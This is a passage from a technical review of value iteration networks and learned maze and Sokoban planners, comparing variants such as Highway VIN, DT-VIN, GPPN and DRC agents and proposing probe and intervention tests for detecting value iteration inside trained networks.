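| VIN | 7.9% ± 3.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPPN | 1.3% ± 0.6 | 0.7% ± 0.7 | 0.0% |
| VIN with ordinary skip connections | 17.5% ± 5.5 | 0.4% ± 0.2 | 0.0% |
| Highway VIN | 20.7% ± 9.9 | 75.4% ± 10.1 | 90.1% ± 3.1 |

Only the Highway VIN improved with more passes, as value iteration should. Ordinary skip connections weren't enough to produce this improvement, and removing either the random actions or the filter gate made the Highway VIN worse. On 15×15 mazes, a Highway VIN with 100 passes solved 98.6% of tasks that needed 60 to 100 steps, while the best VIN solved 76.2%.

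### The Dynamic Transition VIN: 5,000 passes

Wang, Wu and colleagues changed the kernels as well as the training. Their Dynamic Transition VIN (DT-VIN) computes separate transition kernels for each cell, as the Hyper-VIN did, but uses a single small convolution that reads the three-by-three patch of map around the cell. With four Q channels, this takes 324 weights, compared with 36 for shared kernels. A softmax makes each kernel's nine weights positive and makes them sum to 1, like probabilities. Without the softmax, gradients exploded and the network failed on every task.

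The other change is an extra training objective, the adaptive highway loss. An ordinary VIN learns only from the move it chooses after the last pass, while DT-VIN also learns from the moves it would have chosen earlier, once the goal's influence has had time to reach the agent's position. If the shortest route is $l$ steps long, training checks the move at every pass from $l$ onwards that is a multiple of ten. For a 43-step route in a network with 600 passes, it checks passes 50, 60, 70 and so on up to 600, and the gradient from the first check travels back through only 50 passes.

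Checking every pass regardless of route length worked worse than having no extra checks, probably because it penalizes early passes for wrong moves in cells that information about the goal can't have reached yet.

In these mazes, the agent moves in four directions without turning. The table gives the best success rate for each network.

| Maze | Shortest path | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
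|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35×35 | 1–100 steps | 68.4% | 95.7% | 90.7% | 100.0% |
| 35×35 | 100–200 steps | 0.0% | 0.4% | 65.5% | 100.0% |
| 35×35 | 200–300 steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.4% | 99.8% |
| 100×100 | 1–600 steps | 45.1% | 75.7% | 69.1% | 100.0% |
| 100×100 | 600–1,200 steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| 100×100 | 1,200–1,800 steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |

DT-VIN used 600 passes on the smaller mazes and 5,000 on the larger ones. On the larger mazes, the other networks did best with 600 passes. With three-cell kernels, 600 passes can't carry a value along a route of more than 600 steps, so the zeros in the last two rows are unsurprising. The VIN and the Highway VIN did no better with 5,000 passes, and the GPPN needed too much memory to run that many.

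DT-VIN succeeded on 300-step routes much more often with 600 passes than with 300, as the reach formula suggests. Replacing its separate kernels with shared ones reduced success considerably. These tests suggest that long routes require both enough passes and a planning problem that represents walls correctly. Training DT-VIN also requires knowing the length of the shortest route for every example.

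### Training at the fixed point

Zhao and colleagues removed the long gradient path altogether. When value iteration has settled, another backup changes nothing. If $f$ is one backup, $r$ the reward map and $\theta$ the network's weights, the settled values $v^*$ satisfy

$$v^* = f(v^*, r, \theta)$$

This is a fixed point, and differentiating both sides gives the gradient without going back through the passes:

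$$\frac{\partial v^*}{\partial \theta} = \Big(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial v}\Big)^{-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the derivatives on the right are taken at $v^*$. Consider a single cell with $v = r + 0.9v$, whose settled value is $10r$. Ordinary training would find the effect of $r$ on the value by adding up 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, with one term per pass, until the sum approached 10. The formula gives 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 directly.

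On a full map the matrix is too large to invert, so Zhao and colleagues solve for the gradient by a separate iteration. About 15 steps of this iteration were enough on maps from 15 to 49 cells wide, regardless of how many passes the planner used. The planner still spreads information one neighbourhood at a time. The method also requires values that have nearly settled, and it did worse than ordinary training when the planner ran for only 10 passes.

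Fixed-point training worked much better for a gated planner than for the VIN. On 75×75 maps, a convolutional variant of the GPPN reached almost 100% success with 120 passes, whereas neither an ordinary VIN nor one trained at the fixed point had meaningful success. In another task, each cell of a 36×36 map stood for a pair of joint angles of a robot arm. Fixed-point training raised the gated planner's average success from 70.6% ± 36.1 to 93.6% ± 1.7, but the VIN's fell from 74.8% ± 8.2 to 56.3% ± 20.9. Zhao and colleagues grouped their results by map size, not route length, so we can't tell from them how far these planners carry information along a winding route.

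### Shortcuts across the map

Other designs avoid passing every value from cell to cell. Tamar and colleagues proposed a hierarchical VIN, in which one planning loop's value map becomes an extra input to another loop. If the first loop plans on a map shrunk to a quarter of its width, 20 passes with three-cell kernels cover 80 cells of the original map, and the second loop only has to fill in local detail. But a corridor one cell wide may disappear when the map shrinks, so this approach suits open terrain better than mazes.

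Chaplot and colleagues replaced local updates with a transformer, whose attention layers let every cell read from every other cell. Their Spatial Planning Transformer uses five such layers on maps of any size. In principle, a distance can pass directly between two cells with no obstacle between them, so the number of updates should depend on the number of obstacles, not the length of the route. The winding corridor has 15 straight stretches, so it would need about 15 updates instead of 126. Five layers are too few for that, so the network would have to use some other method there.

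The network learned from correct distances, not just moves. Its test maps had at most five randomly placed obstacles. The scores below are the share of free cells where the predicted distances imply an optimal move, not the success rate for whole routes.

| Map size | VIN | GPPN | Spatial Planning Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15×15 | 86.2% | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| 30×30 | 83.6% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| 50×50 | 80.8% | 92.0% | 99.4% |

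With 15 to 20 obstacles on 50×50 maps, the transformer's score fell to 92.0%, compared with 84.9% for the GPPN. Chaplot and colleagues limited the other planners to about the same running time as the transformer, which restricted how many passes they could make.

The transformer's lead is uncertain, because Ranjan, Bhakta and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Differentiable Spatial Planning using Transformers*, couldn't reproduce it. Their version scored 84.4% on 15×15 maps and 84.8% on 30×30 maps, below the GPPN's published scores. They had to write the code and generate the maps themselves, and they suspect that differences in the obstacles or the definition of accuracy explain the gap. Zhao and colleagues also couldn't get good results from their own version.

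Much of the recent work uses diffusion planners, which start with a random plan and refine all of it at once, so the number of refinements needn't grow with the length of the route. *Accelerating Diffusion Planners in Offline RL via Reward-Aware Consistency Trajectory Distillation* (2025) describes a planner that produces up to 384 steps of a maze route in a single refinement. In one test setting, *Diffusion ReRoll* (2026) generates a complete plan of 500 or 1,000 steps before the agent moves. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) uses 50 refinements on small mazes that were not in the training set. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025), which combines diffusion with tree search, reports that its lead over other diffusion planners grows with the size of the maze.

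These tasks differ too much from DT-VIN's for a direct comparison. A limited search found no VIN-type planner from 2025 or 2026 that outperforms DT-VIN on routes longer than 1,000 steps.

### What timing can a working planner show?

In the corridor example, the goal's influence advanced one cell per sweep. That pattern requires three-cell kernels, a discount and values that start at zero. A planner can work without any of these, and its timing then looks different:

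| Planner | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Three-cell kernels, a discount, values starting at 0 | Cells become active one step further along the corridor in each pass |
| Wider kernels, or one recording per block of passes | The active region grows by several cells at a time |
| No discount and a penalty for every step | All cells change in the first pass, then stop changing in order of distance |
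| Values starting from a good estimate | Small corrections, possibly with no visible wave |
| A coarse map followed by a fine one | Large areas change together before the details do |
| Attention, or refinement of a whole plan | Distant cells can change in the first pass |

The first four patterns are compatible with value iteration. In a Highway VIN recorded only at the end of each block, the wave could advance ten cells between recordings. DT-VIN's kernels sum to 1, so they contain no discount, and this would produce the third pattern if training gave open floor a negative reward. A network could therefore be planning, or even running value iteration, without showing a wave that advances one cell per pass.

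The reach formula puts a firm limit on networks that pass information only through convolutions. If the goal moves, a cell $d$ columns or rows away needs at least $2d/(F-1)$ passes to react. A network that reacts sooner must have another route for the information, such as attention.

Networks with the same planning loop can differ in whether they reach goals farther away than step-by-step backups can cover. With only 20 passes, Wang, Li and colleagues' VIN reached the goal in 63.0% of the 15×15 tasks that needed 60 to 100 steps. Even if a third of the steps were turns, at least 40 moves would remain, twice what one-cell backups can cover in 20 passes. The network must have used wider kernels, shortcuts past walls or regularities in the mazes. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' 15×15 mazes, which involved no turning, the VIN's success fell to zero on routes of more than 30 steps, and 30 was the smallest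 number of passes they tried.

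## What traces should value iteration leave inside a network?

Tamar and colleagues fixed the VIN's planning loop in advance, so we can work out from its design seven traces that value iteration should leave inside a network. Networks that solve mazes by other methods leave some of the same traces, so the most useful tests are those where the methods should produce different results. The predictions below assume correct rewards and transitions and a discount factor of 0.9.

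### Traces in the activations

A VIN holds a value for every cell, including cells the agent will never visit, and a researcher can plot these values as a map. In a network with many channels, several might encode the value jointly, so the researcher trains a probe to predict each cell's true value on new mazes. The probe is usually a weighted sum of the channels at that cell.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict a Sokoban agent's future moves. Two of their checks also suit value probes. They trained similar probes on the raw input, to measure how well a probe could predict without the network's computation. They also compared probes that read one cell with probes that read a three-by-three patch. If the wider probe does little better, each cell probably stores its own information.

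If all values start at zero, they become non-zero in order of distance from the goal, forming a front that spreads outward. A researcher can look for this front by recording the probe's output after every pass, noting when each cell first changes, and comparing that with the length of the route to the goal. Wide kernels and other features of a working planner can blur the front, as explained earlier. When Ishida and Henriques tested their planners on a moving agent, they started the value map from the previous step's values instead of zeros. A planner run this way may show no front after the first step unless the maze changes or the agent discovers something new.

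The value map also doesn't depend on where the agent is, because a VIN uses the agent's position only after the last pass. This let Tamar and colleagues share one run of the planning loop among all training examples from the same map. To test another network for this property, a researcher can keep the maze and goal fixed, move the agent, and compare the probe's outputs at cells far from the agent's old and new positions.

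### Traces in the weights

The kernel for an action should have its weight on the cell the action leads to, as in the hand-set kernels described earlier, because the action's value depends on that cell. Information therefore travels in the opposite direction to the action. For example, the kernel for stepping east passes a cell's value to the cell on its west.

To look for such kernels in another network, a researcher can plot the weights that connect the channels holding the value in one pass to the same channels in the next. The channels may not match the actions one to one, even in a VIN. A single layer's weights can also be hard to interpret, because one layer can mix the channels in a way that the next undoes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, avoided this problem in a Sokoban agent by multiplying consecutive linear layers together.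 They could then plot a single nine-by-nine kernel from the image to each gate of the ConvLSTM.

### Traces that need an intervention

The easiest way to detect a maximum over action channels is to change the score of an action that isn't the best one. Suppose that at some cell, stepping east scores 0.81 and stepping north scores 0.6. Raising north's score to 0.8 should change nothing at other cells. Raising it to 0.9 should add 0.09 to the cell's value and, in the next pass, 0.081 to the value of a neighbour whose best route runs through the cell. A network that adds or averages the channels would already respond to the smaller change. In some networks the strongest channel suppresses the others, so north's score would fall towards zero, whereas taking a maximum leaves it at 0.6.

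Values should settle if the network runs for longer. Each sweep of exact value iteration multiplies the largest error on the map by at most 0.9. If the researcher adds 0.5 to the value of one cell, the disturbance should spread to its neighbours and fade, and after 20 sweeps no cell should be off by more than 0.5 × 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.06. Some correct planners, such as VProp and MVProp, would fail this test because they keep a cell's old value whenever it is higher than the new one, so the raised value would never fade.

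The last trace appears when someone edits the maze after the values have settled. If a door opens or a new reward appears, the improvement spreads outwards by one step per sweep and stops where the best routes don't change. Closing a door takes much longer to settle. In the corridor from the first section, the cell values are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656. If a wall appears between the second and third cells, the three cells beyond it can no longer reach the goal, so their true value is 0, but each is still updated from a neighbour with a high value. Over the next three sweeps, the highest value among them falls from 0.81 to 0.729, 0.656 and 0.59, and it takes 42 sweeps to fall below 0.01.

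Values that rise in a fast wave after an improvement and decay slowly after a loss would be strong evidence of repeated Bellman backups. A planner that restarts from zero has no outdated values to correct, so to see this difference the researcher has to edit the map between passes or use a network that keeps its hidden state from one move to the next.

### Four rival algorithms

A network could also solve mazes in at least four other ways:

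- Breadth-first flooding spreads a mark or a step count from the goal and never revises it.
- Path extension lengthens pieces of a path forwards from the agent (or from a box, in Sokoban) and backwards from the goal until they meet. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this method to their Sokoban agent.
- Dead-end filling closes every floor cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, and repeats this until no such cell is left. In a maze without loops, only the route remains open.
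- A fixed heuristic, such as heading straight for the goal, needs only the goal's position and perhaps the nearest walls.

The table compares the simplest version of each method with value iteration. A real network could combine several of them.

| Trace | Value iteration | Breadth-first flooding | Path extension | Dead-end filling | Heading straight for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of each cell | Discounted future reward | Step count or mark | Direction of travel, on path cells only | Open or closed | Direction of the goal |
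| Where changes begin | Goal and other rewards | Goal | Goal and agent or box | Dead ends | Goal, spreading through walls |
| Kernel weights | On the cell ahead | On all neighbours | On the cells ahead and behind | On all neighbours | On all neighbours |
| Choice between moves | Highest value | First signal to arrive | First or strongest path | Whatever stays open | Closest to the goal's direction |
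| Agent's start moves | No change | No change | New path | Changes near the old and new start | No change |
| Extra passes | Values settle | No change after the last cell | Path settles | No change after the last dead end | No change once the goal's position has spread |
| A door closes | Values behind it fade slowly | Old marks remain | Blocked path shrinks back | New dead ends fill up | No change |

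Shifted kernels alone are weak evidence for value iteration, because path extension needs them too. The direction of the shift is more informative. In value iteration, a cell's value depends only on the cells its actions lead to, whereas extending a path forwards requires a cell to receive the path from the cell behind it. Kernels that pass information forwards in this way would suggest that the network does something instead of, or in addition to, value iteration.

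### The two-goal test

Suppose a corridor has goal A, with a reward of 1, at one end and goal B, with a reward of 2, at the other. The goals are 11 steps apart, and reaching either one ends the episode. For a cell $d$ steps from a goal with reward $R$, the route to that goal is worth $R \times 0.9^{d-1}$.

| Steps to A | Steps to B | Value of going to A | Value of going to B | Value iteration | Flooding |
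|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.775 | A | A |
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.861 | A | A |
| 3 | 8 | 0.81 | 0.957 | B | A |
| 4 | 7 | 0.729 | 1.063 | B | A |
| 5 | 6 | 0.656 | 1.181 | B | A |
| 6 | 5 | 0.590 | 1.312 | B | B |

The two methods disagree in the third, fourth and fifth cells. Value iteration leads to the doubled reward if it is at most six steps farther away than the other goal, since $2 \times 0.9^6$ is 1.06 and $2 \times 0.9^7$ is 0.96. Flooding from both goals at once always leads to the nearer goal. The simplest versions of path extension and of heading straight for the goal make the same choices as flooding here. Dead-end filling leaves the whole corridor open, so it doesn't favor either direction.

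The network's activations should also show a change of preference, which a flood would not produce. For an agent in the third cell, going to A looks best from the third sweep, with a value of 0.81. In the eighth sweep, information about B reaches that cell and the preference switches to B.

This internal evidence matters because a modified flood could make the same final choices as value iteration. If the wave from B had a head start of seven passes and ties went to A, flooding would choose B from exactly the same cells, but without changing its preference in any cell.

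Doubling both rewards distinguishes value iteration with a discount from value iteration with a fixed penalty per step. With a discount, the agent still accepts six extra steps, because only the ratio of the rewards matters. With no discount and a penalty of 0.15 per step, it accepts six extra steps when the rewards are 1 and 2 (a total penalty of 0.9), but 13 when they are 2 and 4 (a total of 1.95).

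### Other tests that separate the algorithms

Unequal step penalties rule out plain flooding, which can't switch from the muddy route to the longer clean one in the first section's example. *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (2017) describes value iteration as a generalization of Dijkstra's algorithm, a search that extends the route with the lowest total penalty so far. Dijkstra's algorithm would also choose the clean route, so we can't tell from the agent's choice whether it uses that algorithm or value iteration.

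Random transitions can make value iteration favor a longer route. Suppose an agent can take a safe route of five steps, worth 0.656, or an icy shortcut of two steps. Half the time, the first step of the shortcut takes the agent to a cell beside the goal, worth 1. Otherwise the agent slides into a side corridor 20 steps from the goal, worth 0.135. The shortcut is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.135), or about 0.51, so value iteration selects the safe route.

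If a door then opens and puts the side corridor five steps from the goal, the shortcut's value rises to about 0.75 and value iteration selects it. A search that gives the ice a fixed penalty would not switch, because the door changes neither of the agent's intended routes.

Moving the agent tests whether a method builds a map around the goal or one particular path. Value iteration and flooding from the goal both pass, because their maps stay the same when the agent moves. A flood that starts from the agent would fail, because its step counts would change throughout the maze.

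A wall between two nearby cells helps distinguish value iteration from methods that ignore the route. In the earlier 12-step detour example, value iteration gives the cell in front of the wall a value of 0.31, which first appears in the twelfth sweep. An agent heading straight for the goal would treat that cell as two steps away. The researcher should time the change in the probe's output, not just any change in the activations, because a network could send the goal's position through walls in some channels while running value iteration in others.

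Some of these tests require unfamiliar mazes. Training only on plain floor doesn't teach a network what mud or ice means. If the network ignores them, it could still be running value iteration with the wrong costs. Training it further on muddy mazes would fix this but could also change its algorithm. The moved-start and wall tests need no new kinds of cell, so they are the safest to begin with. A researcher can also try to imitate unequal rewards by strengthening the network's activations at one of two identical goals.

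### The identification problem

When moves are deterministic and all steps cost the same, the agent's behaviour can't reveal its values. The best move leads to the neighbouring cell with the highest value, counting the goal as the highest of all. Let $s_a$ be the cell that action $a$ leads to, and let $g$ be any function that preserves order, so that a higher value always gives a higher result. Then

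$$\arg\max_a V(s_a) = \arg\max_a g\big(V(s_a)\big)$$

The agent would therefore take the same routes with either set of values, so testing it on more mazes of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two sets.

Random transitions remove most of this freedom, because an arbitrary rescaling can change which action has the higher average value. Suppose one action leads to a cell worth 1 or a cell worth 0 with equal probability, and another always leads to a cell worth 0.45. The risky action is better because it averages 0.5. If we take the square root of every value, the risky action still averages 0.5, but the safe one is now worth 0.67. With enough choices of this kind, only the scale and the zero point of the values remain uncertain.

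Probing the network doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose a network stores only $d$, the number of steps to the goal. If there are equal numbers of cells at each distance from 1 to 20, a linear function of $d$ explains about 93% of the variation in the discounted value $0.9^{d-1}$. A value probe would therefore score well on a network that contains no discounted values. If the network had a separate channel to mark each distance, the score would be perfect, because the probe's own weights could supply 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on.

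One safeguard is to train probes for rival quantities, such as step count and straight-line distance, and test them where the quantities differ. In the two-goal corridor, for example, the cells next to A and B are both one step from a goal, but their values are 1 and 2.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A network may contain information that it doesn't use, so a probe can find channels that predict a quantity but have no effect on the agent's moves. Taufeeque and colleagues report that earlier probes on a Sokoban agent gave weight to channels that only correlated with its plan. Changing the agent's activations with a probe for its own movements redirected it in 20.7% of cases, while changing channels identified by direct inspection redirected it in 53.2%.

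Interventions also need controls, because a large enough change to the activations may alter behaviour for unrelated reasons. Bush and colleagues repeated their interventions on a Sokoban agent using random vectors of a similar size. On average, the random vectors still produced the intended route in 4% to 34% of trials, depending on the layer and the puzzle type.

Value iteration allows a more demanding test, because it predicts how large a change should be needed to alter the agent's move. In the two-goal corridor, an agent in the third cell goes towards B because the next cell that way has a value of 1.063, compared with 0.9 for the next cell towards A. If a researcher lowers the higher value to 0.95 just before the network chooses a move, the agent should still go towards B, but at 0.85 it should turn towards A. If the agent turned around after any small change, or only after a very large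 one, the probe would probably not be measuring the value that the network uses.

### Why test a VIN first?

If a freely trained network fails these tests, either it doesn't run value iteration or the tests can't detect value iteration in a trained network. Running the tests on a VIN first, as a positive control, would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a linear probe recovers 90% of the variation in the true values from a VIN and 88% from a freely trained network. The freely trained network's score would be only 2 points below the VIN's, though 12 points below a perfect score.

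Probing a VIN's Q channels would be a fairer control than reading its value map. The value map is trivial to read, while a freely trained network may spread its values over many channels. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the Q channels, and the value is their maximum, so the probe could make errors even on a perfect planner.

A trained VIN is also an imperfect example of value iteration. Ishida and Henriques's VIN often scored collisions above legal moves. In another of their tests, where the agent had to explore and turn, some of the VIN's higher values appeared inside obstacles, and the agent ended up switching back and forth between two orientations. A trained VIN might therefore fail a sound test for value iteration because its values are wrong.

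Tests for these traces would be best tried first on a VIN whose rewards and kernels are set by hand, on open floor where shared kernels can represent every move correctly. If a test fails there, the problem is in the test. The next step would be a trained VIN, along with a planner that represents walls more accurately, such as CALVIN. Ishida and Henriques report that CALVIN's rewards and values function as expected in value iteration.

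These tests also need negative controls. A network with hand-set weights that perform breadth-first flooding should fail the two-goal test, and if a value probe scores as well on it as on a VIN, the probe doesn't distinguish the two algorithms. An untrained network with the same architecture would show how much a probe can extract from the maze image alone.

A limited search found no study that ran this set of tests on a trained VIN or used a VIN as a positive control for a freely trained network. The closest are the partial checks described earlier: Tamar and colleagues' plot of the value map, Ishida and Henriques's comparison of legal and illegal moves, and Lee and colleagues' Hyper-VIN experiment.

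## Can a freely trained recurrent agent match the built-in planners?

The GPPN has no value map and no maximum operation, but Lee and colleagues trained it on the correct move for every position in a maze. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) instead trained a general-purpose recurrent agent on rewards alone and compared it with a VIN on two tasks. The agent did slightly better than the VIN at navigation and much better at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

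### The DRC agent

The agent is called DRC(D,N), for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It has a stack of D ConvLSTM layers and runs through the whole stack N times before each move. One run is a tick. DRC(3,3), the version that did best on most of the paper's tasks, therefore makes nine layer updates per move:

1. A convolutional encoder turns the image into a grid with 32 channels. In Sokoban, each position in this grid corresponds to one square of the board.
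2. In each tick, every layer updates its memory from the encoded image, its own previous state and the output of the layer below. The bottom layer uses the top layer's output from the previous tick instead.
3. After the last tick, a small fully connected network reads the whole grid and outputs the move probabilities, along with an estimate of the reward still to come.

Each layer has its own weights and reuses them at every tick. The memory carries over to the next move, so the agent can continue an earlier computation.

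With kernels three cells wide, information can move one cell per layer update, or nine cells per move, which is enough to cross a Sokoban board in a straight line. The DRC can also spread information faster by pooling. After each tick, it takes the average and maximum of every channel over the whole grid, combines them using learned weights and feeds the result to every position. Kernel width therefore doesn't limit how far information travels in the DRC, as it does in a purely convolutional planner. When Guez and colleagues removed the pooled signal, the agent learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance.

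The core of the DRC is close to a GPPN, since both repeat an LSTM update at every cell and exchange information through convolutions. The training signal is very different. The DRC learns by an actor-critic method, a kind of reinforcement learning. Let $v$ be the network's estimate of the discounted reward still to come, $g$ the reward that the agent went on to collect (partly estimated, because training looks only a limited number of steps ahead), and $\pi(a)$ the probability of the chosen move. Training changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

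$$(g - v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)$$

If the estimate was 3 and the agent collected 5, the first factor is 2 and the move becomes more likely. If it collected only 1, the factor is −2 and the move becomes less likely. The network never receives a correct move, route or value map.

The estimate $v$ is a value in the usual sense, but it is a single number for the current situation rather than a map of values. Training uses it as a baseline, and the trained agent picks its moves from the probabilities alone. So a DRC's value output is no evidence that it plans with values.

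### Navigation on open grids

The navigation maps were 32 cells wide, with 12 to 24 square obstacles, each 2 to 10 cells across. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for hitting an obstacle and −0.01 for any other step. The table shows the share of maps solved after two amounts of training, measured in moves made by the agent.

| Agent | After 1 million steps | After 10 million steps |
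|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 30% | 99% |
| VIN | 80% | 97% |
| CNN | 3% | 90% |

The VIN's built-in loop gave it a large early advantage, but the DRC had caught up by the end of training. The loop is designed for an agent that moves between neighbouring cells, as it does on these maps, and the VIN had only about 20,000 weights to train, compared with millions for the DRC. Guez and colleagues also gave the VIN the agent's position, while the DRC had to learn to find the agent in the image.

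Lee and colleagues saw no such head start, as their GPPN outperformed the VIN even with the fewest training mazes. Perhaps a built-in loop helps more when the training signal is weak, because a reward at the end of a route carries less information than a correct move at every step. The two experiments also used different maps and networks, so this explanation is uncertain.

A VIN's score also depends heavily on the setup. *Value Propagation Networks* reported only 15.6% for VINs trained with reinforcement learning on maps of the same size. Guez and colleagues tried 64 combinations of settings for the VIN and plotted the average of the five best runs, which may explain part of the difference.

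### Sokoban

In Sokoban, the agent moves up, down, left or right around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner can never move again. Bush and colleagues note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means no fast general solution is known.

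Guez and colleagues generated levels with four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 interior surrounded by walls. An agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 120 steps. The agents trained on 900,000 levels, and the table shows how many unseen levels from the same generator they solved.

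| Agent | Built-in planning | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep convolutional network) | None | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Builds a tree of future states | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Value iteration on a grid | 12% | 56% |

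All three agents with built-in planning did worse than an ordinary CNN. According to Bush and colleagues, DRC agents outperform MuZero, which runs a tree search on a learned model of the game.

The VIN needed several changes before it could play Sokoban. Guez and colleagues put the DRC's encoder in front of it to process the pixel images. They couldn't supply the agent's position directly, so they replaced the step that reads the Q channels at the agent's cell with a learned mask $A$:

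$$q_a = \sum_s A(s)\,\bar Q_a(s)$$

If the mask is 1 at the agent's cell and 0 elsewhere, this is the same as the original step. If the mask covers several cells, it blends their Q values.

They also tried a second update rule, which adds the reward map directly to each Q channel and multiplies the convolved values by an explicit discount. In total they tested 102 combinations of update rule, learning rate, and numbers of passes, Q channels and reward channels, and again plotted the average of the five best runs. So poor tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 43 percentage points.

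### Why is one value per cell too few?

In Sokoban, unlike in a maze, the state includes the positions of the boxes as well as the agent's. On an empty 8×8 interior, the number of ways to place four identical boxes is

$$\binom{64}{4} = 635{,}376$$

The agent can then stand on any of the 60 remaining squares, which gives 38,122,560 states. The VIN has one value for each of the 64 squares. Inner walls reduce the number of states, but with 32 open squares there are still about a million.

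Value iteration would work on the full set of states, given enough memory, but the VIN's loop runs on single cells, so it can't represent anything that depends on the agent and a box together. In a corridor one square wide that runs east and then turns north towards a target, a value map over cells would rise steadily, as if a box could follow the corridor all the way. But the box can't get round the corner, because the agent would have to stand south of it to push it north, and there is a wall there.

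A VIN can still solve some levels because it computes a new plan after every move. Its reward map could mark the square from which the agent should make the next push, and the loop could guide the agent there. But the hard part of the puzzle is working out which push is best, and the few convolutional layers before the loop would have to do that.

The results fit this account. The VIN finished 2 points behind the DRC on the task where states are cells and 43 points behind on Sokoban, where they aren't. However, the Sokoban VIN was by far the smallest network in the comparison, with about 63,000 weights, which may explain some of that gap.

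The same count limits what the DRC could be computing. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) trained a DRC(3,3) whose recurrent layers hold 192 numbers per square, or 19,200 for the whole 10×10 board including its outer walls. The agent can't store a separate value for each of a million states. If it runs value iteration, it must use a compressed form or solve a smaller problem, such as one with a single box, where the box and the agent have only 992 joint positions on 32 open squares.

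### Levels unlike those in training

The DRC's results on new levels make it unlikely that it scores well by memorizing levels. When Guez and colleagues cut the training set to 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) solved 6.5 percentage points fewer test levels than training levels. For the smaller DRC(1,1), the gap was 33.5 points. They also tested agents trained on levels with four boxes on levels with seven. DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5% and DRC(1,1)'s by 18.5%, compared with 34% reported earlier for I2A.

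These tests kept the board at the same size, which the DRC's final layer requires. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that layer with simple readouts that work on boards of any size and left the ConvLSTM layers unchanged. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels measuring more than ten squares in both dimensions. It also solved simple zigzag levels up to 15×15, but failed on all larger ones, however much extra time it had.

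Exact value iteration would solve a longer zigzag if it ran for more sweeps. The failure suggests that the DRC's learned procedure has a limited range, but the new readouts may also have contributed, since they matched the original final layer on only 77.9% of moves on medium-difficulty levels.

### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues then tested whether a trained DRC uses extra computation. They forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its recurrent layers kept running. The image doesn't change meanwhile, so any benefit must come from the hidden state. They used medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker DRC had failed to solve in ten attempts. The extra steps improved the DRC's performance by about 5%, while an LSTM without a grid showed no such improvement.

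Later studies found gains of similar size. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 2 billion steps, and it then solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium ones. Six extra steps of computation raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

Bush and colleagues gave five extra steps to two other versions that each make nine layer updates per move. DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers, solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels. DRC(1,9), which repeats a single layer and so is closest to a VIN or GPPN, solved only 0.8% more, so the benefit depends on more than the number of updates.

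The extra time seems to prevent hasty pushes. Bush and colleagues designed levels in which a box and a target sit side by side at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. If the agent immediately pushes the first box onto its target, it blocks the corridor and can't finish. Their DRC(3,3) solved none of the 200 levels without extra time and the vast majority with it. The 200 levels are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, but Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar pattern in standard levels. When the agent failed a level that it could solve with six extra steps, it had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

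The agent also delays without being forced to. Taufeeque and colleagues observed that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though every step has a penalty. Six forced idle steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Most of the circles therefore appear to give the agent time to compute.

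Extra time helped more on problems with longer solutions, which is expected if information spreads along a route step by step. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no correlation between the benefit and the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. The lack of correlation is some evidence against an A*-like search. The effect of solution length doesn't favour value iteration over other kinds of propagation, because flooding and path extension also take longer on longer routes.

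The slight drop beyond 16 extra steps is also hard to interpret. Extra sweeps don't harm exact value iteration, but they could make a learned approximation less accurate, because the board rarely stays unchanged for that long during training.

### Which algorithms remain possible?

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour: an agent plans if it generalizes to new situations, learns from limited data and makes good use of extra time. The DRC meets this definition, but Bush and colleagues point out that complex learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour. Those rules might need several ticks to take effect, so extra time could help them too.

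The solve rate is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. The ResNet solved 96% of levels with no memory between moves, so a high score doesn't require recurrent computation. The gains from extra time are more informative because they show that the DRC's hidden state keeps improving its decisions while the input stays the same. But they don't show whether that state contains discounted values, distances or pieces of a path.

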